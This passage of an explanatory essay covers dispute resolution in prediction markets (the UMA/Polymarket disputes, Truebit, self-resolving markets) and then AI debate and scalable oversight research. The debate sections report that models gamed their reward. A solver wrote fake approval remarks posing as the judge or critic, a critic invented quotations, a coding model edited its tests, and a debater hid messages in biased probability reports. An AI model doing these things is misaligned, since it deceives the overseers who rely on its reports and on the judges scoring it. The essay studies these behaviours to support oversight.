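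Disputes are rare. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 among 159,447 proposals on Polymarket, about 1%. Most disputes may not involve cheating. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, found that more than half of the challenges they studied concerned answers submitted too early.

### How many false claims get through

Suppose checking a claim costs 5 and catching a false one pays 100. A cheat gains 50 if nobody checks the claim and loses 100 if somebody does. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

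Checking makes money on average when more than 5% of claims are false, so more people check above that rate and people stop checking below it. Cheats likewise make more false claims when checking is rare and fewer when it is common. They break even when checkers examine a third of all claims, because a cheat then gains 50 two times in three and loses 100 the other time. The two sides balance when 5% of claims are false and a third of all claims are checked, which leaves about 3.3% of all claims false and unnoticed.

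Changing the payoffs has some odd effects:

| Payoffs | False claims | Claims checked | False and unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5% | 33% | 3.3% |
| Cheats lose 200 if caught | 5% | 20% | 4.0% |
| Checkers earn 200 for catching a false claim | 2.5% | 33% | 1.7% |
| Both of these changes | 2.5% | 20% | 2.0% |
| Cheats gain 200 if nobody checks | 5% | 67% | 1.7% |

A harsher penalty does not reduce cheating in this game, because less checking is then enough to deter cheats, so checkers do less and more false claims get through. A higher reward for checkers does reduce cheating, because checking then pays even when false claims are rarer. Doubling the bond has both effects if the checker receives all of it. UMA pays out only half, which weakens the reward but also makes it expensive for cheats to dispute their own proposals to use up the only challenge each one allows.

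The last row of the table shows how attacks could improve accuracy. Suppose that 2% of claims are false because of honest mistakes. If there are no cheats, a check earns 2 on average and costs 5, so nobody checks and all the mistakes go unnoticed. Cheats who gain 50 from a successful lie raise the share of claims that are false and unnoticed to 3.3%. But if cheats gain 200, checkers examine two-thirds of claims and catch honest mistakes along with the lies, so the share falls to 1.7%. With these numbers, attacks make the system more accurate if a successful cheat gains more than 150. This assumes that checkers know roughly how common false claims are, and that a lie does no more harm than a mistake.

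### Paying checkers when nobody cheats

If nobody cheats or makes mistakes, every check loses 5, so people stop checking. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) describes a similar temptation for Bitcoin miners, who should check that transactions are valid but can save effort by skipping the check. Luu and colleagues (2015) named this problem the verifier's dilemma.

The dilemma could easily affect UMA. If 1% of answers are wrong and a successful challenge earns $375, checking an answer earns $3.75 on average, and less if several people are checking, because only the first can challenge. That would not pay for an hour of reading about a foreign treaty. Traders with money at stake have a reason to check anyway, but many systems have no one with such a stake.

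*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) describes Truebit, a system for running computations that are too expensive to run on a blockchain, which tries to solve the problem by planting errors. A solver posts the result of a computation, and verifiers can challenge it. About once in every thousand tasks, Truebit makes the solver submit a wrong answer. Verifiers cannot predict when this will happen, and those who report the error receive a large jackpot, so they can earn money even if no solver ever cheats.

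This is expensive because Truebit in effect pays for a check of every task, or for ten checks if ten verifiers share the jackpot. If a check costs 5 and one task in 1,000 contains a planted error, the jackpot must be at least 5,000, which averages 5 per task. The jackpot also limits how large a task can be. At the same error rate, if Truebit can pay at most 100,000, a verifier has no reason to spend more than 100 on a check.

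A verifier's income also depends on luck. Someone who checks 1,000 tasks has a 37% chance of finding no planted errors and therefore earning nothing. Verifiers can reduce this risk by forming a pool in which one member does the computation and shares the result, but then there are fewer independent checks than there seem to be. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* proposes replacing the jackpots. Several chosen solvers would each submit an answer, and a formal dispute would follow if the answers differed. Outsiders could still challenge an answer, in case the solvers had copied from one another.

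Planted errors work well for computations because anyone who repeats the calculation will find any error, planted or not. They would be harder to use in a betting market, where a planted false answer about a news event would have to resemble a real attempt at fraud. Otherwise, checkers might learn to spot only the planted ones.

### The ruling on the Ukraine minerals deal

Finding an error does not help if the final ruling is wrong. In March 2025, a Polymarket contract with about $7 million in trading volume let traders bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Someone proposed Yes although the two countries had not reached a qualifying agreement, and someone else challenged the answer. Liu and colleagues recount that the token holders still voted to uphold Yes. Under UMA's rules, a challenger who loses the vote also loses the bond.

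One of the Yes voters, BornTooLate.eth, had about 1.3 million UMA tokens and was among the five largest stakers, according to *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker*. The article found no sign that anyone had made a large profit from the ruling, so the motive is unclear. A few months later, *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, found that the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes. The 13 largest controlled more than 65%, enough to decide any dispute if they voted together.

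Large holders can also influence how others vote. Stakers lose tokens if they vote against the majority, so someone who is sure the answer is No but expects Yes to win does better by voting Yes. *SoK* warns that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth if large holders visibly back a wrong answer early. UMA's secret ballot makes this harder, but it can't stop a large holder from announcing how it will vote.

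Polymarket acknowledged that the market had "resolved against the expectations of our users", according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. It denied that this was a market failure, refused refunds and promised clearer rules.

UMA's general defence against corrupt votes is that they would destroy confidence in its token. Stakers have to wait a week to withdraw their tokens, and UMA expects the price to fall sharply in that time if holders of 65% of the stake vote for a false ruling. Liu and colleagues object that this loss is unrelated to the profit from a particular market. For example, if voters with $10 million of tokens pass a false ruling and the price falls by 10%, they lose $1 million, but they still come out ahead if they have bets that pay $2 million. They also collect the tokens that the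 honest minority loses as a penalty.

Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone who disagrees with a vote post a bond and appeal to a trusted second panel. The panel could confiscate the stake behind a wrong vote and use it to compensate traders. A market would go to a vote only if enough stake was at risk to make manipulation unprofitable, and voters would receive a payment to cover the cost of checking the evidence. In simulations based on past Polymarket disputes, this payment came to at most about $120 for 99% of the markets that qualified, under the main assumptions about costs. The design depends on who sits on the panel, because the panel has the final say.

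### What has changed since 2025

In August 2025, UMA's voters agreed to let only approved proposers submit answers on Polymarket, as The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reported. Polymarket chooses which markets the restriction covers, and anyone can still challenge an answer. A proposer needs at least five proposals in the previous six months and at least 95% accuracy to qualify.

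UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reported that wrong proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month, compared with August. Excluding careless proposers is a plausible cause, though other things may have changed between the two months. As a side effect, people who check answers for the reward now have fewer errors to find.

The restriction does not limit concentrated voting power. A *Wall Street Journal* analysis, described in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026), found that the ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes in most disputes. At least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and in about a fifth of disputes at least one voter had a bet on the outcome. More than 1,150 markets had gone to arbitration in 2026 by mid-May, more than in all of 2025.

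One prominent voter, known as Scout, admitted to voting on markets in which he held bets. He told the newspaper that the choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest". Traders do have a reason to study the evidence, which disinterested voters may lack, but a trader who has bet on Yes can profit by voting Yes even when he knows the evidence favours No.

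Some disputes concern the meaning of the question as much as the facts. In June 2026, the token holders had to rule on whether Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, had sold any Bitcoin by 31 May. It had sold 32 bitcoins before the deadline but disclosed the sale only on 1 June. Challengers had disputed two proposed answers of No, and Yes shares were trading at 12 cents despite the timely sale, according to The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026). Traders in such a market have to predict how voters will interpret the rules as well as judge what happened.

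A planned Polymarket token might replace UMA's in disputes, according to The Paypers' *Polymarket overhauls exchange infrastructure, launches USDC-backed Polymarket USD token*. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), a security review of the software that links UMA to Polymarket's new contracts, mentions that a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can settle a stuck market. But the old process was still in use in December 2026, when a market about the wallets of Bitcoin's anonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, went to a final review after two challenges, EconoTimes reported.

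### Settlement without ever learning the truth

A ruling is still possible in the minerals case because the evidence is public. Nobody will ever observe the answer to some questions, such as how many jobs a country would have lost without a particular policy. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose paying forecasters on such questions according to what a later forecaster believes.

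Participants forecast one at a time, and each can see all earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of closing. When it closes, most forecasters receive a payment based on how much closer they moved the forecast to the final one. The last few receive a flat fee instead.

The payment uses the same kind of scoring rule as the markets that Huang and Shoham studied, with the final forecast in place of the outcome. If r is the final probability of Yes, a forecaster who changes the probability from p to q earns r·ln(q/p) + (1 − r)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). If this amount is multiplied by $100, someone who raises the forecast from 50% to 70% gains about $17 if the final forecast is 80% and loses about $17 if it is 40%.

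A forecaster might exaggerate to influence the final forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues prevent this by having enough people forecast afterwards, each with their own evidence. Suppose every forecaster has an independent clue that is right two times in three. By their formula, 62 later forecasters guarantee that the final forecast a person expects is within one percentage point of their honest estimate, whatever they report. If the clues are right four times in five, 21 are enough. Each forecaster then does best by being honest, provided the others are honest too.

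The proof needs several assumptions:

- Forecasters are rational, do not mind risk and know this about one another.
- They start with the same beliefs about the question and about how reliable everyone's evidence is.
- Different pieces of evidence lead to different forecasts, so that others can work out what a forecaster knows.
- Once the true answer is given, one person's evidence says nothing about another's.
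- Nobody's evidence is almost worthless or almost conclusive.

The assumption of independent evidence is probably the hardest to meet. If most forecasters have read the same misleading article, later forecasters will repeat its error instead of correcting it, and anyone who forecasts differently will lose money. Srinivasan and colleagues also leave for future work the case where evidence takes effort to collect. The verifier's dilemma could recur in that case, because a forecaster who expects the others to do no research has little reason to do any.

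Honesty is also not the only stable outcome. Everyone could repeat the same forecast, but they would earn nothing because no forecast would improve on the one before it. Everyone could also swap the meanings of Yes and No and receive the same payments as if they had told the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues consider both outcomes less plausible than honesty.

Srinivasan and colleagues' model does not include a manipulator who is willing to lose money to change the final forecast. In an ordinary market, a trader who correctly reverses a manipulation is paid once the outcome is known. In their market, that trader earns money only if the last forecaster also resists the manipulation. They mention that the organiser could put trusted people at the end of the sequence. This would help, but the market would then depend on those people's judgment.

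There is little evidence of how self-resolving markets would work in practice. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of the field, discusses a conventional market that predicted with 75% accuracy whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications were taking too long, so the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the actual results, so the review does not count this as evidence for self-resolving markets. The review compares a conventional market that pays out on its own final price to a bubble, in which an asset is worth only what the next buyer will pay. Srinivasan and colleagues' design differs from such a market, but they had not tested it on real forecasters and call such tests the most important next step.

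## Debate between AI systems before a weaker judge

A self-resolving market has to pay forecasters even though nobody will ever learn the true answer. Companies that train AI models have a similar problem. They reward a model for answers that human raters prefer, but raters may not be able to tell whether a long proof or a complicated program is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding a second model that is rewarded for exposing the first one's mistakes.

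In the design by Irving and colleagues, two equally capable models see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. One model's win is the other's loss. Neither has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. Irving and colleagues hoped that training on many debates would teach models to answer truthfully from the start, because a false answer would let the opponent win. After training, a model could answer questions without a debate.

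### Narrowing a lie to one checkable step

Suppose a model claims that there are 26 primes between 1 and 100, when there are 25. The judge can check whether a single number is prime but has no time to check all 100. The rules make the model split its claim in two, so it says that there are 16 primes up to 50 and 10 above. The critic, the opposing debater, knows that the upper count is right and challenges the lower one. The model must then split that claim too, and at each split at least one of the two new counts must be too high.

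| Range in dispute | Primes claimed | True number |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 1–50 | 16 | 15 |
| 26–50 | 7 | 6 |
| 39–50 | 4 | 3 |
| 45–50 | 2 | 1 |
| 48–50 | 1 | 0 |
| 49–50 | 1 | 0 |
| 49 | 1 | 0 |

The model ends up claiming that 49 is prime. The judge sees that 49 is 7 × 7, and the critic wins. Because each split halves the range, about 40 splits would be enough to narrow all the numbers up to a trillion down to one.

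Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle any problem in the class PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with limited memory, but may need an enormous amount of time. A judge who checks a single model's answer can settle only problems whose solutions are quick to verify.

Real debates depend on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They tested it on pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture and argued for different digits, one of them correct, by revealing six pixels in total. The judge, a small neural network, recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, but the honest program won 88.9% of the debates. It won only 74.4% when the liar did not have to name a digit in advance. This was an easy test for honesty, since the liar could choose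 misleading pixels but not invent them.

### Winning the verdict instead of being right

The vote count settles a bet on an election, but a debater who is right is rewarded only if the judge agrees. The judge's mistakes therefore affect which arguments debaters are rewarded for making.

Random mistakes do limited harm. If a judge picks the honest side in 70% of debates on every kind of question, debaters still win more often by being honest. Suppose instead that a judge is right 90% of the time but always falls for one statistical fallacy, which decides the other 10% of questions. On those questions, debaters who use the fallacy beat those who expose it, so training would make the models less honest where the judge most needs help. Irving and colleagues worry about this kind of bias because people tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe.

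Truth seems to have little advantage when nobody argues against a falsehood. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who talked to a single AI model and were unsure of the answer found true and false claims equally persuasive. False claims were less persuasive than true ones only to people who were already confident of the truth. In a debate, then, the advantage of honesty may depend heavily on the opponent's ability to refute lies.

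Debate has one advantage over a market, where correcting a small error earns little. In the prime example, the critic wins outright even though the count is off by only one. The critic's reward also does not depend on a supply of attackers, since a developer can run debates whether or not either model lies. But the critic's skill might depend on attackers. Irving and colleagues warn that once both models are honest, they could forget how to expose lies, and lying would then win debates again for a while.

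### False arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The critic in the prime example knew which half of each range contained the error. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that debaters often lack this knowledge. They had people argue about physics questions before human judges and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this an obfuscated argument.

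Their simplest illustration uses a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value and none above it. The critic knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot tell which without factoring the number, and splitting the ranges further does not help.

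The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. In Barnes and Christiano's general recipe, the debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then defends that claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has assumed enough falsehoods to support the answer.

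The judge cannot reject all such arguments, because honest ones can look the same. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and fails if any of them is false. An honest critic who can't find the false step can say only that there must be one somewhere, and a dishonest critic can say the same about a true argument. If one step is false and each debate checks a random step, the judge needs nearly 700 debates for an even chance of finding it.

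A trader who knows that a number is not prime can bet on that without finding a factor, but the critic in a debate has to point to the false step.

One solution is to make the model write out its whole argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. But writing out every step in a form a person could check requires much of the work that debate was meant to save.

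### Letting the critic be unsure

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, instead let the critic answer with probabilities, much as a trader does. The debate has the following steps:

1. A model called the prover breaks its claim into a few subclaims.
2. A second model, the estimator, states how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
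3. The prover picks one subclaim and bets that its probability is too high or too low.
4. The prover breaks that subclaim down in turn, and the process repeats until the judge can check what is left.

The prover's gain or loss on a bet is proportional to the error in the estimator's probability. In the last round, the judge's answer settles the bet. In earlier rounds, the estimator's probability for a claim has to match the probability implied by its estimates for the claim's parts.

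Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true but gives a 0% chance that all ten are true. If the prover bets that 90% is too low for one of the subclaims, it gains 10 points nine times in ten and loses 90 points one time in ten. The prover therefore gains nothing on average, and the estimator can reject the argument without knowing which subclaim is false.

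Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any prover, some estimator can keep these gains close to zero with computation comparable to the prover's. Their bound on the estimator's work rises about eightfold with each extra subclaim, so the prover can offer only a few at a time. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists, and it constructs one using the true answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training also produces one.

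#### Why the argument must be stable

The same tactic can defeat a true argument. If a conclusion requires ten subclaims and all are true, a dishonest estimator can insist that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. Its estimate is off by 100 percentage points for the conclusion but by only 10 for each subclaim. If the argument had 1,000 necessary subclaims, the estimate for each would be off by only 0.1 percentage points, and the prover could gain very little by betting against it.

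An honest prover therefore needs a stable argument, in which small errors about the subclaims cannot cause a large error in the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if the probability of misjudging the conclusion is at most ρε whenever the probability of misjudging each subclaim is at most ε. If the conclusion depends on every step, ρ equals the number of steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies find a drug effective, in a case where two-thirds of them do. To overturn that conclusion for certain, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong. So an estimator who denied it would have to be at least 25 percentage points off about some study, however many studies there were. In this case, ρ is 4.

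Training also takes more debates when ρ is larger. With d rounds, it takes on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal about who is lying. Ignoring constants, four rounds would take 256 debates if ρ is 4 and 10,000 if ρ is 10.

An honest prover without a stable argument loses, even if its answer is true. This is safer than letting false arguments win, but a protocol that rejected most true answers would be of little use. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that stable arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence, but that it is an open question how often debaters can find it. Barnes wrote in a comment on the article that the protocol does not solve the original examples of obfuscated arguments. A 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability, but long arguments that need every step still have a high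 ρ. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs instead.

The protocol also assumes the estimator has access to all of the prover's knowledge. Irving acknowledged in the same discussion that a stronger prover could make arguments the estimator cannot defend against, and that a systematic bias in human judges could make the result unsafe.

### Tests with model and human judges

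Most experiments have used models not trained to debate. These experiments often compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues unopposed. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of a model read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and quotations from the story.

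| Judge | Without help | With one consultant | With two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% correct | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This supports the idea that persuasive skill is less dangerous when an equally skilled opponent can answer.

But the debaters also gave the judge quotations from a text that it could not otherwise see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but it had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy was probably easy to beat, because the consultant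 had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

#### When a critic helps a weaker model

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, made it harder for debate to show an advantage. A stronger model solved a problem and defended its own solution, so it did not have to argue for an answer it thought was wrong. In the debates, a critic also said whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles with answers the researchers could check automatically.

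The score in the table averages how well the judge identified correct solutions and how well it identified incorrect ones, so a judge could not score well by approving everything. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of cases where its verdict was right.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
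|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points (+7.3 with simpler instructions) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

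In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. The share of incorrect solutions that these judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairs, the critic was about as accurate as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. A critic can therefore make a judge less careful, much as herding makes traders less careful.

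These conditions are a plausible explanation, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The same two pairs failed to meet both conditions, so the study cannot show whether either condition alone would be enough. The pairs that improved were also the most capable.

A single critique provided nearly all the benefit. In the pairs that improved, removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. On the programming tasks, adding a second independent consultant instead of a critic did not match the effect of debate, so the extra computation alone does not explain the gain. These results support asking for a second opinion, but they provide little evidence about the process in the prime example, where many rounds of argument narrow a lie to one step.

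#### Human judges and their prior beliefs

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments on ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. About half the participants started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. All participants chose between a true statement and a false one, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

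Among people who read a debate and answered on their own, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The evidence is weaker than this contrast suggests. The debate percentages are consistent with 92 people giving 38 correct answers before the debate and 53 after, and 53 out of 92 is not reliably better than guessing. The debate group also started below 50%, so even random answers after the debate would have raised its accuracy by almost nine points on average.

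Carro and colleagues got better results when they combined individual judgments into group votes weighted by confidence. The accuracy of these votes rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not measurably improve accuracy. Confidence was a useful guide, since people who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time.

Model judges varied much more. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models had little room to improve, since they already answered most of the questions correctly.

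Carro and colleagues instructed some of the models to hold a false general belief so that they would start out wrong. With these instructions, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. These results are hard to compare with those for people, because a model that keeps its false belief may be following its instructions rather than failing to understand the debate.

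Model judges on a panel could also conform to a mistaken majority. When seven copies of one model discussed a debate, those in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and an incorrect one 8.6% of the time. With a mixture of models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and an incorrect one 27.8% of the time. Using several judges may therefore help only if they do not share weaknesses.

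The debaters in these experiments received no reward for winning, so they could not learn a judge's weaknesses from its verdicts. Carro and colleagues note that debaters in another study, trained by reinforcement learning to win, did learn to exploit their judge.

### Honest arguments with a hidden purpose

A debater can also mislead the judge about something the verdict does not cover. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A model that wants people to blame poor maintenance can win honestly while choosing evidence that points to neglect. The bridge really is unsafe, so the opponent gains nothing by pointing out the slant.

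Holland and colleagues analyse a mathematical version of this problem. A debater reports a probability for each step of a long computation, and the opponent can challenge a report that is too far off. The debater can shift every report slightly up or down to convey a hidden message. Small enough shifts barely affect its chance of winning, but the information they reveal can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

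For example, suppose each step is a fair coin toss and the rules tolerate an error of one percentage point. The debater reports a 51% chance of heads every time to send one message and 49% to send the other, and a random draw with the reported probability decides each result. After 100 steps, there will be about 51 or 49 heads, give or take five, which reveals almost nothing about the message. After 10,000 steps, there will be about 5,100 or 4,900, give or take 50, and a reader could guess the message correctly about 98% of the time.

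Holland and colleagues partly remedy this by letting the opponent challenge the average error over a run of recent rounds. Averaging over 100 rounds can reveal a steady bias about a tenth as large as a single round can, but the judge has to do more checking. Smaller biases can still go undetected, as can biases that change direction and cancel out. The method also needs a correct probability to compare with each report, and no such number exists for how much of the evidence about a bridge should concern its maintenance.

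## Training a model against a critic

Irving and colleagues proposed rewarding models for winning debates, but few experiments have done so. Arnesen, Rein and Michael did in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), and judges became more accurate. But each debater had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, so the experiment could not show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers of its own. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026).

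In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and receives a score for each attempt. Training then makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. When nobody has the right answers, a judge has to score the attempts. Developers often use another AI model as the judge because people cannot read the output fast enough. The model being trained may then learn to raise its score without doing the task better, which is called reward hacking.

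In a companion article of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton give the example of a programming model that earns a high score by changing the tests its code has to pass. They worry that a model that often gets away with this could learn to disregard what users want in other tasks too.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. A solver wrote a solution, a critic attacked it, and a judge decided whether the final answer was correct. A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both solver and critic, with different instructions for each role, and learned from both. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout and could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

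The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was r, the share of votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's was 1 − r. If six of the eight votes accepted the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. If the critic turned one more vote against the solution, the rewards became 0.625 and 0.375.

The critic gains as much from persuading the judge to reject a correct solution as from exposing a mistake, so its attacks help only if it is easier to convince the judge of real mistakes than of invented ones.

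Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure results, except in one comparison run that rewarded the solver for matching them. They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions to mathematics problems are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of those and five of the 30 wrong ones. The correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the correctness of the solutions is 0.76. If the solver then learns to make everything sound convincing, the judge might accept 69 of the correct solutions and 25 of the wrong ones. The coefficient falls to 0.29. The solver's reward rises by a third because the judge now accepts 94 solutions instead of 70, but the solver still gets only 70 problems right.

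### What happened without a critic

Something similar happened when the solver had no opponent. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell, and the judge's reliability declined steadily.

The solver had learned to write remarks as if from the judge or the critic, approving its own work. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

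One of the problems concerned a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile while the boss adds nine letters to it, one at a time. Letter 8 is typed by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible afterwards. Each of the first seven letters may or may not still be waiting, which gives 128 possible piles. The solver answered 128 because it treated letter 9 as always coming next. But letter 9 might already be typed, or might arrive at any point in the afternoon, so the correct answer is 704. The solver also wrote that the critic could find no flaws, although no critic was taking part, and the judge accepted the answer.

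### What changed with a critic

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy rose more slowly, reached a higher peak and then stayed near it. The table shows peak accuracy on problems the model had not trained on.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% | 71.74% | 3 |
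| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.74% | 73.69% | 4 |
| Correct answers | 77.30% | 75.85% | 1 |

Training on the correct answers beat training on the judge's verdicts by 4.67 percentage points. The critic added 2.11 points, about 45% of that gap. Kenton and colleagues call this fraction the share of the performance gap recovered.

That percentage is much less certain than the improvement. If training on correct answers had peaked at 75.85%, the lower end of its interval, the same 2.11 points would be 66% of the gap. If the runs with a critic had peaked at 73.69%, the share would be 23%. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that training with a critic reaches the higher peak. They acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The four runs with a critic also used different word limits or instructions,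 though their results were similar.

Comparing peak accuracies understates the benefit of a critic. A developer without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and would probably train a solver for too long if it had no critic. Training past the peak did much less harm when there was a critic.

Training against a critic helped, but the model needed more steps to reach its peak. To keep training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, to a quarter of its usual value. Also, only about half of the training examples taught the model to solve problems, while the rest taught it to criticise.

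#### One attack compared with two

In both versions of the experiment, the solver was trying to win the judge's votes whether or not its answer was right. One version added a critic that tried to sway the judge the other way. The results therefore compare a judge under one influence with a judge under two opposed influences. They do not show that a judge does better in either case than when nobody is trying to influence it.

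The judge at the start of training, before the model had learned what would persuade it, is the closest comparison here to a judge that no one is trying to game. With a critic, the judge's reliability stayed fairly close to its starting level for a long time but did not clearly improve. The critic thus made the judge more robust, which is a weaker result than Hanson and Oprea's claim that manipulators can make markets more accurate.

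### What the critic learned to say

Some of the critic's objections were valid. In one problem, the solver calculated the lowest value of an expression by assuming that a sum could reach a certain limit. The critic pointed out that no positive numbers produce that sum, and the judge correctly rejected the solution. In another problem, the critic accused a correct solution of contradicting itself, and the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the accusation.

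The critic also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. This won an occasional vote but rarely a majority.

In most runs, the critic had instructions to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. A critic instructed to argue against every solution ended up behaving the same way. The reward of 1 − r gives the critic nothing for admitting that a solution is right, and this reward affected its behavior more than the instructions did.

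Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie. They compare it to a defence lawyer, who makes the strongest available case whether or not the client is guilty. After training, a developer would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the critic, so the critic's honesty matters only if it affects what the solver learns. But the critic would then no longer be there to correct any bad habits that survived training.

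### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

In a further test, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then hardly solve the problems itself and had to rely on what the other two wrote.

Without an opponent, the solver learned to exploit this judge even faster. A critic slowed the decline, and letting the solver reply slowed it further. With both the critique and the reply, the solver became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a critique alone. The reply did not help in preliminary tests with the normal judge, which was already staying reliable.

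In the debates, the critic invented quotations from the solution, claimed that the solver had misread the question, and used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. The solver responded in the same style. The extra round still helped, perhaps because the solver could expose the critic's bluffs. In one debate, the critic vaguely told the judge to look closely at the calculus, the solver explained why the calculus was standard, and the judge correctly accepted the solution.

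### Players told to mislead the judge

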